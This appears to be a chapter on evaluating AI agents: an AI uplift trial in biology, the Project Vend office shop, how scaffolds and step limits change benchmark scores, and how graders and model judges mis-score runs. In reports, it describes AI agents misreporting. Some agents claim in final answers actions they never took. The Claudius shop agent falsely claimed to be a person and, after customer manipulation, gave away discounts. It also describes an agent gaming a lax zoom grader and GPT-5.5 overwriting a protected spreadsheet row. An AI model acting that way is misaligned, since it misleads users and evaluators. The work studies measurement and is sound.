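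The trial ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The groups worked in separate spaces, and each participant attended either in the morning or in the afternoon. Staff supplied the laboratory and materials but gave no technical help. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, and blocked email and messaging for everyone because help from someone with biology training could have skewed the comparison. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

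Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples, and other staff measured them in batches that mixed the two groups. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The main result rested on these nine successes, although participants had spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

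Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either reducing success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. By the formula for comparing robot policies, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

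As in the Toyota study, partial progress was more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. In growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides some evidence of modest help and makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for beginners working under these conditions. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they could have done the whole job alone.

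The result applies to models from mid-2025. Participants received new models during the trial as companies released them. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, most of the models in it were out of date. Researchers can't simply repeat the trial with newer models and the same participants, because those participants have had eight weeks of practice and are no longer beginners.

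### Letting agents operate the instruments

An agent can also do laboratory work by controlling the instruments directly. Connecting the instruments is often the slowest part, because a microscope, a robotic arm and a liquid dispenser may each need different software. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 August that Anthropic was opening a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate such devices. Its role is roughly that of the Model Context Protocol for online services.

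Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" or "set temperature" into instructions for that machine. The driver also provides a file describing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the software will enforce. Some of this information was previously only in paper manuals or known only to experienced staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles. Such limits matter for evaluation because a tester can't know in advance what an unfamiliar agent will try.

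Anthropic says the standard can reduce the work of connecting devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were among the early users, ran one type of experiment about three times faster than before. The quantum computing company QuEra used an agent to develop a controller that brings a laser back to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Both partners were reporting on their own projects, and the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99.3% figure.

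The preview also produced a failure that a sealed code test would never reveal. At the biotechnology company Genentech, foam in protein samples caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that changing the code would not fix it. Anthropic concludes that work of this kind still needs expert oversight. A standard driver can save days of setup, but someone still has to replace the foamy samples before the next run.

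### A shop in an office

In a shop, most of the unpredictability comes from customers. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, first studied this kind of work with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In the original version, a formula calculates sales from factors such as price, day of the week and weather, and a command restocks the machine. Evaluators can restart the simulation with the same money and an empty machine as often as they like.

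In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, which was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

The agent had no body, so Andon Labs employees came to the office to restock the shop for an hourly fee paid from its budget. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach real suppliers. The goods, payments and customers were real, but the evaluators controlled the supply chain, so the shop was only partly a live system.

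The customers behaved in ways that no sales formula would have produced. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then began requesting metal cubes. The agent sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the value of the business. Other customers persuaded it to give them discount codes or free items. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so they were not typical shoppers.

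The shop had many customers, but it counts as only one run for testing whether such an agent can make a profit, because its sales were not independent trials like the robot's attempts with the mug. The first request for a tungsten cube led to the others, and a customer who got a discount showed colleagues that it was possible. If the first customer had asked for something more ordinary, the month might have ended quite differently. Sales data from that one month can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

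On 31 March and 1 April, the agent claimed to be a person and said it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this and declines to generalise from it. In a simulator, Andon Labs could have rerun the episode many times from the morning of 31 March. In the office, it could have restored the fridge, but the customers would still have remembered what happened.

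The partners ran a second phase of the experiment later that year. Anthropic reports that they made several adjustments, and The Decoder describes one of them, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive and approved the shop's strategy. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop began to make money. The new chief executive may not explain these improvements, because the shopkeeper also had better tools and the customers had months of experience with it. Finding out which change mattered would require several shops running at the same time, some with a chief executive and some without, and enough customers who had never dealt with the agent.

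## How the scaffold shapes the score

The chief executive and the better tools in Anthropic's shop were changes to the scaffold. A scaffold shows the model its environment and carries out its actions. It also waits for results, manages the model's memory, retries failed requests and determines when the run ends.

A mistake in any of these jobs can make an agent fail even when the model made the right decision. Han's web agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in all four of its official competition runs, but changes to the scaffold raised its score from 31 to 57 out of 100 in five days. Each score came from a single run on live websites, so luck may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

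### Following one click

Shrunken screenshots caused Han's agent to misplace clicks, including one on the film site IMDb, where it had to select "Movie" on a search form. The scaffold's screenshot was 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the model received it at about 1,440 by 810. The model gave coordinates 287 pixels from the left and 400 from the top, which were correct for the smaller image. The scaffold clicked at almost exactly those coordinates on the full-size page and missed.

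Han confirmed the cause by sending the model a test image with six markers at known positions. The repaired scaffold itself shrinks the screenshot, then uses the ratio to convert the coordinates back. On a real web page, three clicks that had missed by 122 to 189 pixels then landed within 5 pixels of their targets.

Errors can occur before the scaffold clicks anything, when it extracts an action from the model's reply. Han's model sometimes wrote several steps at once and invented the website's responses. In one task, it submitted an answer on the first step without having seen the data. The scaffold now carries out only the first action in each reply. In 15 of 305 runs, the model added stray formatting markers, which the scaffold typed into search boxes along with the search terms. Of the 13 affected runs that Han could grade, 12 failed.

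Even a well-aimed click may appear to do nothing, because browsers draw some dropdown menus outside the page, where Han's screenshots didn't capture them. In one task, the model clicked the same invisible menu nine times before giving up. According to the model's instructions, ending typed text with a line break would press Enter, but the scaffold never pressed it. The model relied on this in 79 of 356 typing actions.

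The scaffold has to wait after an action. If it takes the next screenshot too soon, the model sees a half-loaded page, but long waits use up the time limit. Han replaced a fixed three-second wait after loading a page with one that ends when the page has settled, with a minimum of one second and a maximum of eight.

The scaffold may also report whether the action worked. An early version checked for changes only in the main page. After a successful click inside an embedded frame, it reported that nothing had happened, and the model abandoned an approach that was working. But accurate reports don't always help. In ten tasks where the agent kept repeating itself, Han added messages saying that nothing had changed. The model acknowledged the messages in its reasoning but kept repeating itself and failed all ten tasks.

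Memory matters more as a run gets longer. Han's scaffold sends the model the five most recent screenshots and the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions, so the model loses a number from an older screenshot unless it wrote the number down. Retries and stopping rules can also affect the result. Four runs ended before the first action because requests to the model's provider failed, and Han then added more retries. A stopping rule ended any run after ten scrolls in a row, which cut off an agent that was reading a long table.

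### What the agent sees and does

Evaluators usually choose among three ways of showing a web page to a model, or combine them.

| Format | Main advantage | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Includes charts, images and layout | The model has to aim by pixel and can't see what is off the screen |
| Page code | Gives exact text and links for the whole page | It can be very long and may differ from what appears on the screen |
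| Accessibility tree | Gives a compact list of buttons, fields and labels | It depends on developers labelling things properly, and charts may be missing |

The text in a page's code can differ from the text on the screen. Some websites disguise numbers by storing unusual characters in the code and using a special font to display them as digits. On one site that Han examined, only 3.5% of a line was disguised, but that part contained the value the task required. An agent that read only the code would have missed a number visible on the screen.

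The actions available to an agent affect its score as much. A mouse and keyboard work in almost any program, but the agent has to click accurately and make sure the right box is active before typing. A browser command can select "Vietnam" from a menu directly, which avoids both problems. A script can fill a thousand spreadsheet cells without opening the spreadsheet program. These shortcuts make an agent more reliable, but they also bypass some of the skills a desktop test may be trying to measure.

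A sealed code test needs fewer of these choices because the agent sends a text command and receives text back. The scaffold doesn't have to convert coordinates, and the operating system signals when a command has finished. Developers still have to choose how much of a long output the scaffold shows and what it keeps in memory.

The results in *LongHorizon-Harness* suggest that scaffolds may matter less in tests that use only the command line than in those that also use desktop programs. The paper's scaffold splits a long task among three copies of a model. A manager chooses the next subtask, an executor does it with a fresh memory, and an auditor checks the result but isn't allowed to change it. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the scaffold raised the score from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks, and from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine the command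 line with desktop programs. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the interface may not explain all of the difference between these gains.

### Desktop tasks that need little of the desktop

Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. One task is to install an extension in a code editor, which takes a single command. Another is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a short script, and the grader checks only the finished file.

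Almost half of the benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can navigate a screen. On the official leaderboard, agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen. Withholding the tool doesn't fully separate screen navigation from coding, because the agent may still open a terminal on the desktop and type commands there. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-editing software this way.

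Whether scripts should count depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants its expense reports filed may not care how the agent does it. But if the company's software can't be scripted, a score earned through scripts may be a poor guide to how well the agent would do there.

Scripts can also damage work that the on-screen program would have protected. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between these and the screen. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure but missed one approval. A single score would not show that the two models failed in different ways.

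### Step limits, effort and extra attempts

Most scaffolds stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, and this limit can greatly affect its score. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% on the repaired OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. XLANG Lab also tested agent frameworks, which are more elaborate scaffolds that may add planning tools or a second model. Two of them raised o3's score, according to Yutori's copy of the official results.

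| Step limit | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B | o3 in Agent S2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 56.0% |

Jedi-7B is a small model that finds buttons and fields on a screen. With it, o3 scored almost twice as high in 15 steps as it did alone in 100. This suggests that o3 often chose the right item to click but couldn't locate it precisely. "o3's score" is also an awkward description of the combined result, since Jedi-7B located the items on screen.

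Frameworks seem to add less to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone in 2026 and 81.5% in a framework called Pointer Agent, which also let it run code. It gained 9 points, while o3 gained 28 to 33 at the same limit. The frameworks were different, but newer models may also need less help with the screen.

Some scaffolds make several attempts at each task and choose one to submit. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% in a run that used ten attempts per task. Repeated attempts work on a virtual machine because each one can start from a fresh copy of the desktop, but on a live hotel site, ten attempts at a booking task could create ten reservations.

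OSWorld 2.0 has a default limit of 500 steps, but how much a model can do in a step depends on whether the scaffold allows one action or several. Allowing several raised Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6% and Opus 4.7's from 13.9% to 18.2%. These gains amount to about two and five tasks out of 108, so they could be due to chance. The number of actions changed much more. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps when it could combine them, compared with 190 actions in 190 steps when it could not.

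A higher step limit helps only if the agent would otherwise run out of steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, and it used an average of only 95 steps in the main 500-step experiment. Other faults in the scaffold can hide the benefit of a higher limit. Han first raised the limit from 40 steps to 65 and saw no improvement. After repairing other parts of the scaffold, he compared limits of 40 and 80 on eight tasks, and the agent solved at most one task with the lower limit and four with the higher. Two of those four took fewer than 40 steps, so the higher limit probably explains only part of the gain.

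Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. The main comparison in *OSWorld 2.0* used the highest setting for Claude and GPT-5.5, but ran Qwen 3.7-Plus with extended thinking switched off. Qwen completed three tasks (2.8%), which *LongHorizon-Harness* raised to nine (8.3%). On a subset of 34 tasks, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 20.0% to 34.3%. The new scaffold could send work to the screen or the command line, so its three-part structure may not account for all of the improvement.

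### When the environment stays the same

The effect of a scaffold is hard to isolate on websites and desktops because so much else can vary. ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of this variation by using small puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover. The games change only when the agent acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

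In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC Prize's benchmark, according to the nonprofit's *Results* list. It used a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard scaffold, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The difference comes mainly from memory. OpenAI had investigated the problem that summer, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

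OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises the model's earlier history when it becomes too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later found an even larger gap in its own tests.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for that model at six effort settings, four of which appear here.

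| Effort setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Someone who tested only the standard scaffold would conclude that effort matters enormously, but it appears to make almost no difference with the other scaffold. The two scaffolds' scores still differ by 61 points with effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to keep, so how the scaffold handles the rest of a long history probably matters a great deal too.

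ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code. The model built separate programs for each game, including one for finding a path through a maze. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

Mixing scaffolds can greatly exaggerate progress. ARC Prize lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but doesn't say which scaffold produced each one. The listed scores differ by 92 points, while the gain on the standard scaffold was about 55 points, which is still very large. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% score, and ARC Prize published both results the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

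### One scaffold for everyone, or the best for each model

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal scaffold makes it fair to compare different companies' models. It also thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games by choosing what to write in its visible notes. GPT-6 Astra partly did this, inventing a shorthand to record its plans and the state of a game.

OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available and that its products keep that reasoning. A test that deletes it measures the model under conditions that few customers would encounter. The dispute is partly about whether the standard scaffold was neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the main disagreement as whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features.

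The choice of scaffold can change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard scaffold, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. On ARC Prize's list of each model's best score, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%.

WeaveBench shows a similar problem among scaffolds used for everyday work. *LongHorizon-Harness* reproduces the official results for two models in four of these scaffolds. Two of the four are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the other two work with models from several companies.

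| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own maker's scaffold and worst in the rival's. An evaluator who chose Claude Code as the standard would find Claude far ahead, while one who chose Codex CLI would find it far behind. The gaps were much smaller in the independent scaffolds, and which model led depended on the scaffold. With 114 tasks, those smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

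Testing models with a standard scaffold shows which one does better under one set of conditions. This is useful for tracking progress over time, provided the scaffold stays the same and works properly with every model. Han's first scaffold would have been a poor standard, because a model whose provider didn't shrink screenshots would have had a huge advantage.

A tailored scaffold shows what a model can do with good support. This matters for safety tests because a criminal would not have to use the evaluator's minimal scaffold. Even the best score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may build a better scaffold later. But tailoring makes comparisons less fair when one company spends months on its scaffold and another spends an afternoon. Developers can also fit a scaffold too closely to the test. ARC Prize's adapted scaffold limits this by adding general memory features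 that OpenAI's customers can use, without tools designed for the test's games.

ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result with clear labels. A company buying a finished product needs a third test, which runs the model in the product's own scaffold. If the company were choosing between Claude Code and Codex CLI, it should compare 41.2% with 35.1% and could ignore the other combinations.

Readers need enough detail to tell what the agent had to work with. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld results lists the step limit, the number of runs, whether the agent could use the accessibility tree or run code, and whether it made several attempts. For OSWorld 2.0, Epoch AI records each run's reasoning and tool settings, step limit and estimated cost. A full report should also give the scaffold's exact version, the screenshot size, the waiting times, the rules for memory and retries, and what counts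 as a step.

A report should also state each model's permissions. In Claude Code, Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 51.8% on WeaveBench and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.2%. Qwen had administrator rights on the test machine, while Opus had an ordinary user account, so the gap may partly reflect permissions.

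## Deciding whether the task was done

Once the scaffold ends a run, the grader has to decide whether the agent did what it was instructed to do. In a sealed code test, the product is a program, so the grader can run it. For example, a unit test for a function that adds up invoices gives the function some invoices and compares its result with the correct total. The agent can write the code in any style, because the test checks only what the code does.

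A grader has to infer whether an agent booked a hotel or tidied a spreadsheet correctly from traces such as the cells in a file, the address in a browser or a line in an account's list of reservations, because it can't run the result as it could run code. These traces can lead it to reject a successful run (a false failure) or accept a failed one (a false success). For example, it might reject a booking for the right room because the confirmation page had an unexpected address, or accept a booking for the wrong dates because it checked only the price.

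### Five ways to grade a run

Many benchmarks combine several of these methods.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check: a program inspects files, settings or records after the run | Access to the state, and a rule for what counts as success | Rejects valid alternatives, or overlooks what the rule leaves out |
| Reference answer: a program or model compares the agent's answer with a stored one | An answer that is correct and current | Rejects different wording or formatting |
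| Checkpoints: the grader gives credit for separate parts of the task | Access to the state for every part, and a weight for each | Gives high marks to work that nobody could use |
| Model as judge: a language model reads screenshots, actions or the agent's report | A record of the run | Believes the agent's account, or misses a detail in a long run |
| Person: someone watches or replays the run | A record, written criteria and a lot of time | Misses details, and may disagree with the next person |

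On live systems, evaluators depend heavily on human or model judges because they usually can't query the system's records, stored answers go out of date, and accounts may be slow to show a change.

### Hard cases from OSWorld

OSWorld mostly checks the final state, using rules specific to each task. In one task from Epoch AI's review, the agent must find cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The instruction gives no time of day, but the grader requires noon on both days, so an agent that picks 10 a.m. fails.

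In another task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the grader accepts any lower zoom level. Epoch AI found that an agent could click on the zoom bar, shrink the sheet to an impractical 10%, and still pass. The evaluator could require a zoom level between, say, 80% and 200%, but she would have to justify those limits, and too narrow a range would fail agents that had zoomed out by a reasonable amount.

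A model or a person looking at the screen would probably get both of these right. The hotel task is harder to fix. Its grader looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page. A judge could still grade the task if the page were redesigned, but it would also have to check that no cheaper room was available, and the agent's screenshots may not show the whole list. Checkpoints would help little with the car hire task, because the agent would get credit for the right airport and dates but still lose some for the unstated time.

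Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid. Like its estimate for live data, this figure depends on agreement between its two reviewers. Some errors are clear, such as a stored answer of 24.93 for a task about prices in a table, where Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Others are matters of opinion, such as an instruction to align a text box to the right. One reviewer couldn't tell whether to move the box or the text inside it, while the other thought it clearly meant the text. Epoch AI noticed that people who knew the usual conventions for slides or images were less likely to find such instructions hopelessly ambiguous, so a different pair of reviewers might have produced a different estimate.

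By August 2026, the best agent failed about the same share of tasks. An agent can still score above 90%, because a lax grader, such as the one for the zoom task, gives undeserved credit. But near the top of the scale, a difference of two or three points between agents may be due more to the graders than to the agents.

XLANG Lab had already loosened many of these checks in its 2025 repair. The original graders rejected spreadsheet formulas that differed from the stored ones but gave the same result. For a task that asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, the team had to accept answers whether or not the empty line between them was also double-spaced. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible on purpose, and an agent passes them only by saying so. If a task is wrongly marked impossible, an agent resourceful enough to complete it fails. The team had marked a request to change a code editor's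 background as impossible, until agents did it with an extension.

Changes to websites caused bigger problems. Zhu and colleagues found that changed pages had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section before the repair. They estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite error in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Its designers made 38% of the airline tasks unsolvable on purpose and count leaving the database unchanged as success, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Running such an agent is an easy way to check any final-state grader, since it should score close to zero.

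### How often graders reject good work

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every run. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed. According to the final labels, the benchmark was at fault in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). The agent had succeeded in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other 7. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%.

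The errors varied with the type of grader. WebArena, a benchmark on replica websites, combines answer matching with checks on pages. It wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. The repaired OSWorld wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs and had two broken tasks. In WorkArena, where a program checks records in the business software ServiceNow, Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. This suggests that graders with direct access to records are more reliable, though with so few runs the true error rate could still exceed 10%.

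These percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs. As agents improve, wrong verdicts should make up a larger share of failures, as should set-up faults, and a strict grader also has more correct work to reject. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how many recorded successes were false.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, show how such errors can distort an experiment. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks under four sets of conditions, and people reviewed every run that the automatic grader had marked as a failure. They found between 9 and 14 missed successes under each set of conditions, and correcting these raised the scores by 5 to 8 points.

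Without extra guidance on how to do the tasks, the agent passed 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and 43 when it had 25, according to the automatic grader. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the grader. Among other errors, it rejected correct results when the agent followed them with a stop or an answer in the wrong form.

Rankings can change too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared experts' judgments with the results from the benchmarks' own rules and from GPT-4o as a judge. The table gives the success rates on WebArena tasks.

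| Agent's model | Experts | Benchmark's rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules underestimated every agent and the judge overestimated them all, so neither would be much use as an absolute score. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. Underestimating every agent by the same amount would have preserved the ranking, but the rules scored Claude 24 points too low and Qwen and Llama only 4 points too low.

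*WebChoreArena* (2025) found annotation or grading problems in about a fifth of WebArena's tasks and predicted that scores would stall at around 80%. Some graders, for example, required an exact match when the instructions didn't ask for only the answer.

### Models as judges on live websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested automatic judges on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on live sites. At least two people labelled every run by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. Akkil and colleagues cite the study as showing that earlier automatic methods differed from human labels 20% to 40% of the time. The study's published averages are a little better, at about 21% to 33% depending on the method and the model it used. The verdicts from WebVoyager's judge differed from the human labels on 26% of runs with GPT-4o and 21% with o4-mini.

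WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer, which sometimes describes actions the agent never took. The judge also receives so many screenshots that it can miss the important ones. Another method used only the last screenshot, which may not show whether the agent set a filter forty steps earlier. Both methods became less reliable as runs got longer.

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid these problems. A model first lists the requirements in the instruction, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the most relevant ones. Finally, it uses these screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the task was done, without seeing the agent's answer. With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

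The second figure looks better than the first because errors in opposite directions cancel out. People gave the agent Operator 61.3% and WebJudge gave it 58.3%, a difference of nine tasks, but they disagreed on about 49 of the 300 runs. WebJudge wrongly failed roughly 29 runs and wrongly passed roughly 20. The overall score is usable, but for anyone studying Operator's failures, about one in five of the runs WebJudge marked as failed was actually a success. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, reports a similar balance. Its main judge wrongly passed 79 criteria and wrongly failed 69.

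*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a newer judge that greatly reduces false successes. It writes its criteria before it sees the run, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. It picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately and makes another pass to look for side effects the user didn't request, such as a warranty added to the shopping basket. It also gives separate verdicts on the agent's conduct and the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall can get full marks for conduct, but it fails on outcome because the user has no product.

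Rosset and colleagues compared judges on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs that outside annotators had labelled. Here the false success rate is the share of failed runs that a judge marks as successful, and the false failure rate is the share of successful runs that it marks as failed.

| Judge | Model behind it | False success rate | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
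| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

An old judge became stricter when it was given a better model, producing fewer false successes but more false failures. The Universal Verifier has by far the fewest false successes but also the most false failures. The false-failure figures are rough because the published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs actually succeeded. All the runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B.

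These rates show how much a judge can blur a comparison. If an agent's true success rate is s, the judge's false failure rate is f and its false success rate is g, then

measured score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

If two agents really succeed on 20% and 40% of tasks, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would score them at about 66% and 71%, and the Universal Verifier would score them at about 20% and 32%. The measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the judge's false positive and false negative rates, which is 0.28 for the first judge and 0.61 for the second. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both agents. If the weaker agent describes its failures more persuasively, the judge could score it higher than the stronger one.

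The high scores on WebVoyager also depend on the choice of judge. An agent using GPT-5 scored 90.6% with WebVoyager's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier, the newer judge, rejects a good deal of successful work, so the true success rate may be between the two scores.

### What partial credit adds

OSWorld's original graders mostly scored each task 1 or 0, which suits a two-minute task. In a task that takes a person an hour and a half, an agent that never opens the right file would get the same zero as one that makes a single mistake at the end. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The grader applies them all to the final state, so the agent can work in any order.

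Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% for whole tasks and 54.8% with partial credit. The first score matters to someone who wants to hand over a job and use the result without repairing it. The second measures how much of the checked work was right when the agent stopped, so an expense claim with every field filled in correctly would earn most of the marks even if the agent never submitted it. Partial credit helps developers look for signs of progress, but a score of 54.8% doesn't mean that the agent saves a person 54.8% of the effort, because the person still has to find which parts are wrong.

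Agents with similar partial-credit scores can differ in how many tasks they finish. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% with partial credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%. The larger model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) later finished 21.2% of tasks and earned 53.3% with partial credit, which puts it ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks finished but behind on partial credit. On 108 tasks, though, that lead is less than one task.

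Long checklists make completion rates sensitive to small errors. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete only a quarter of its tasks. One faulty checkpoint can also turn a complete success into a failure, though it barely changes the partial score.

The OSWorld 2.0 team looked for graders that would reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Two people completed each task, and trial runs by strong agents revealed solutions that the designers hadn't expected. One grader, for a task that asks for the shortest walking route, checks only the places along the way, so it would accept a driving route.

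Most checkpoints are programs, but a model judges things like whether an email is appropriate. These judgements account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task. On sample states from 20 tasks, four candidate judges agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints. These rates are much higher than those on live websites, probably because each judge answered a narrow yes-or-no question about a known state. The most accurate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the agents in the main experiments and so judged its own work. *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen 3.7-Plus as both agent and judge. The two papers therefore used different judges, which is another reason to compare their scores cautiously.

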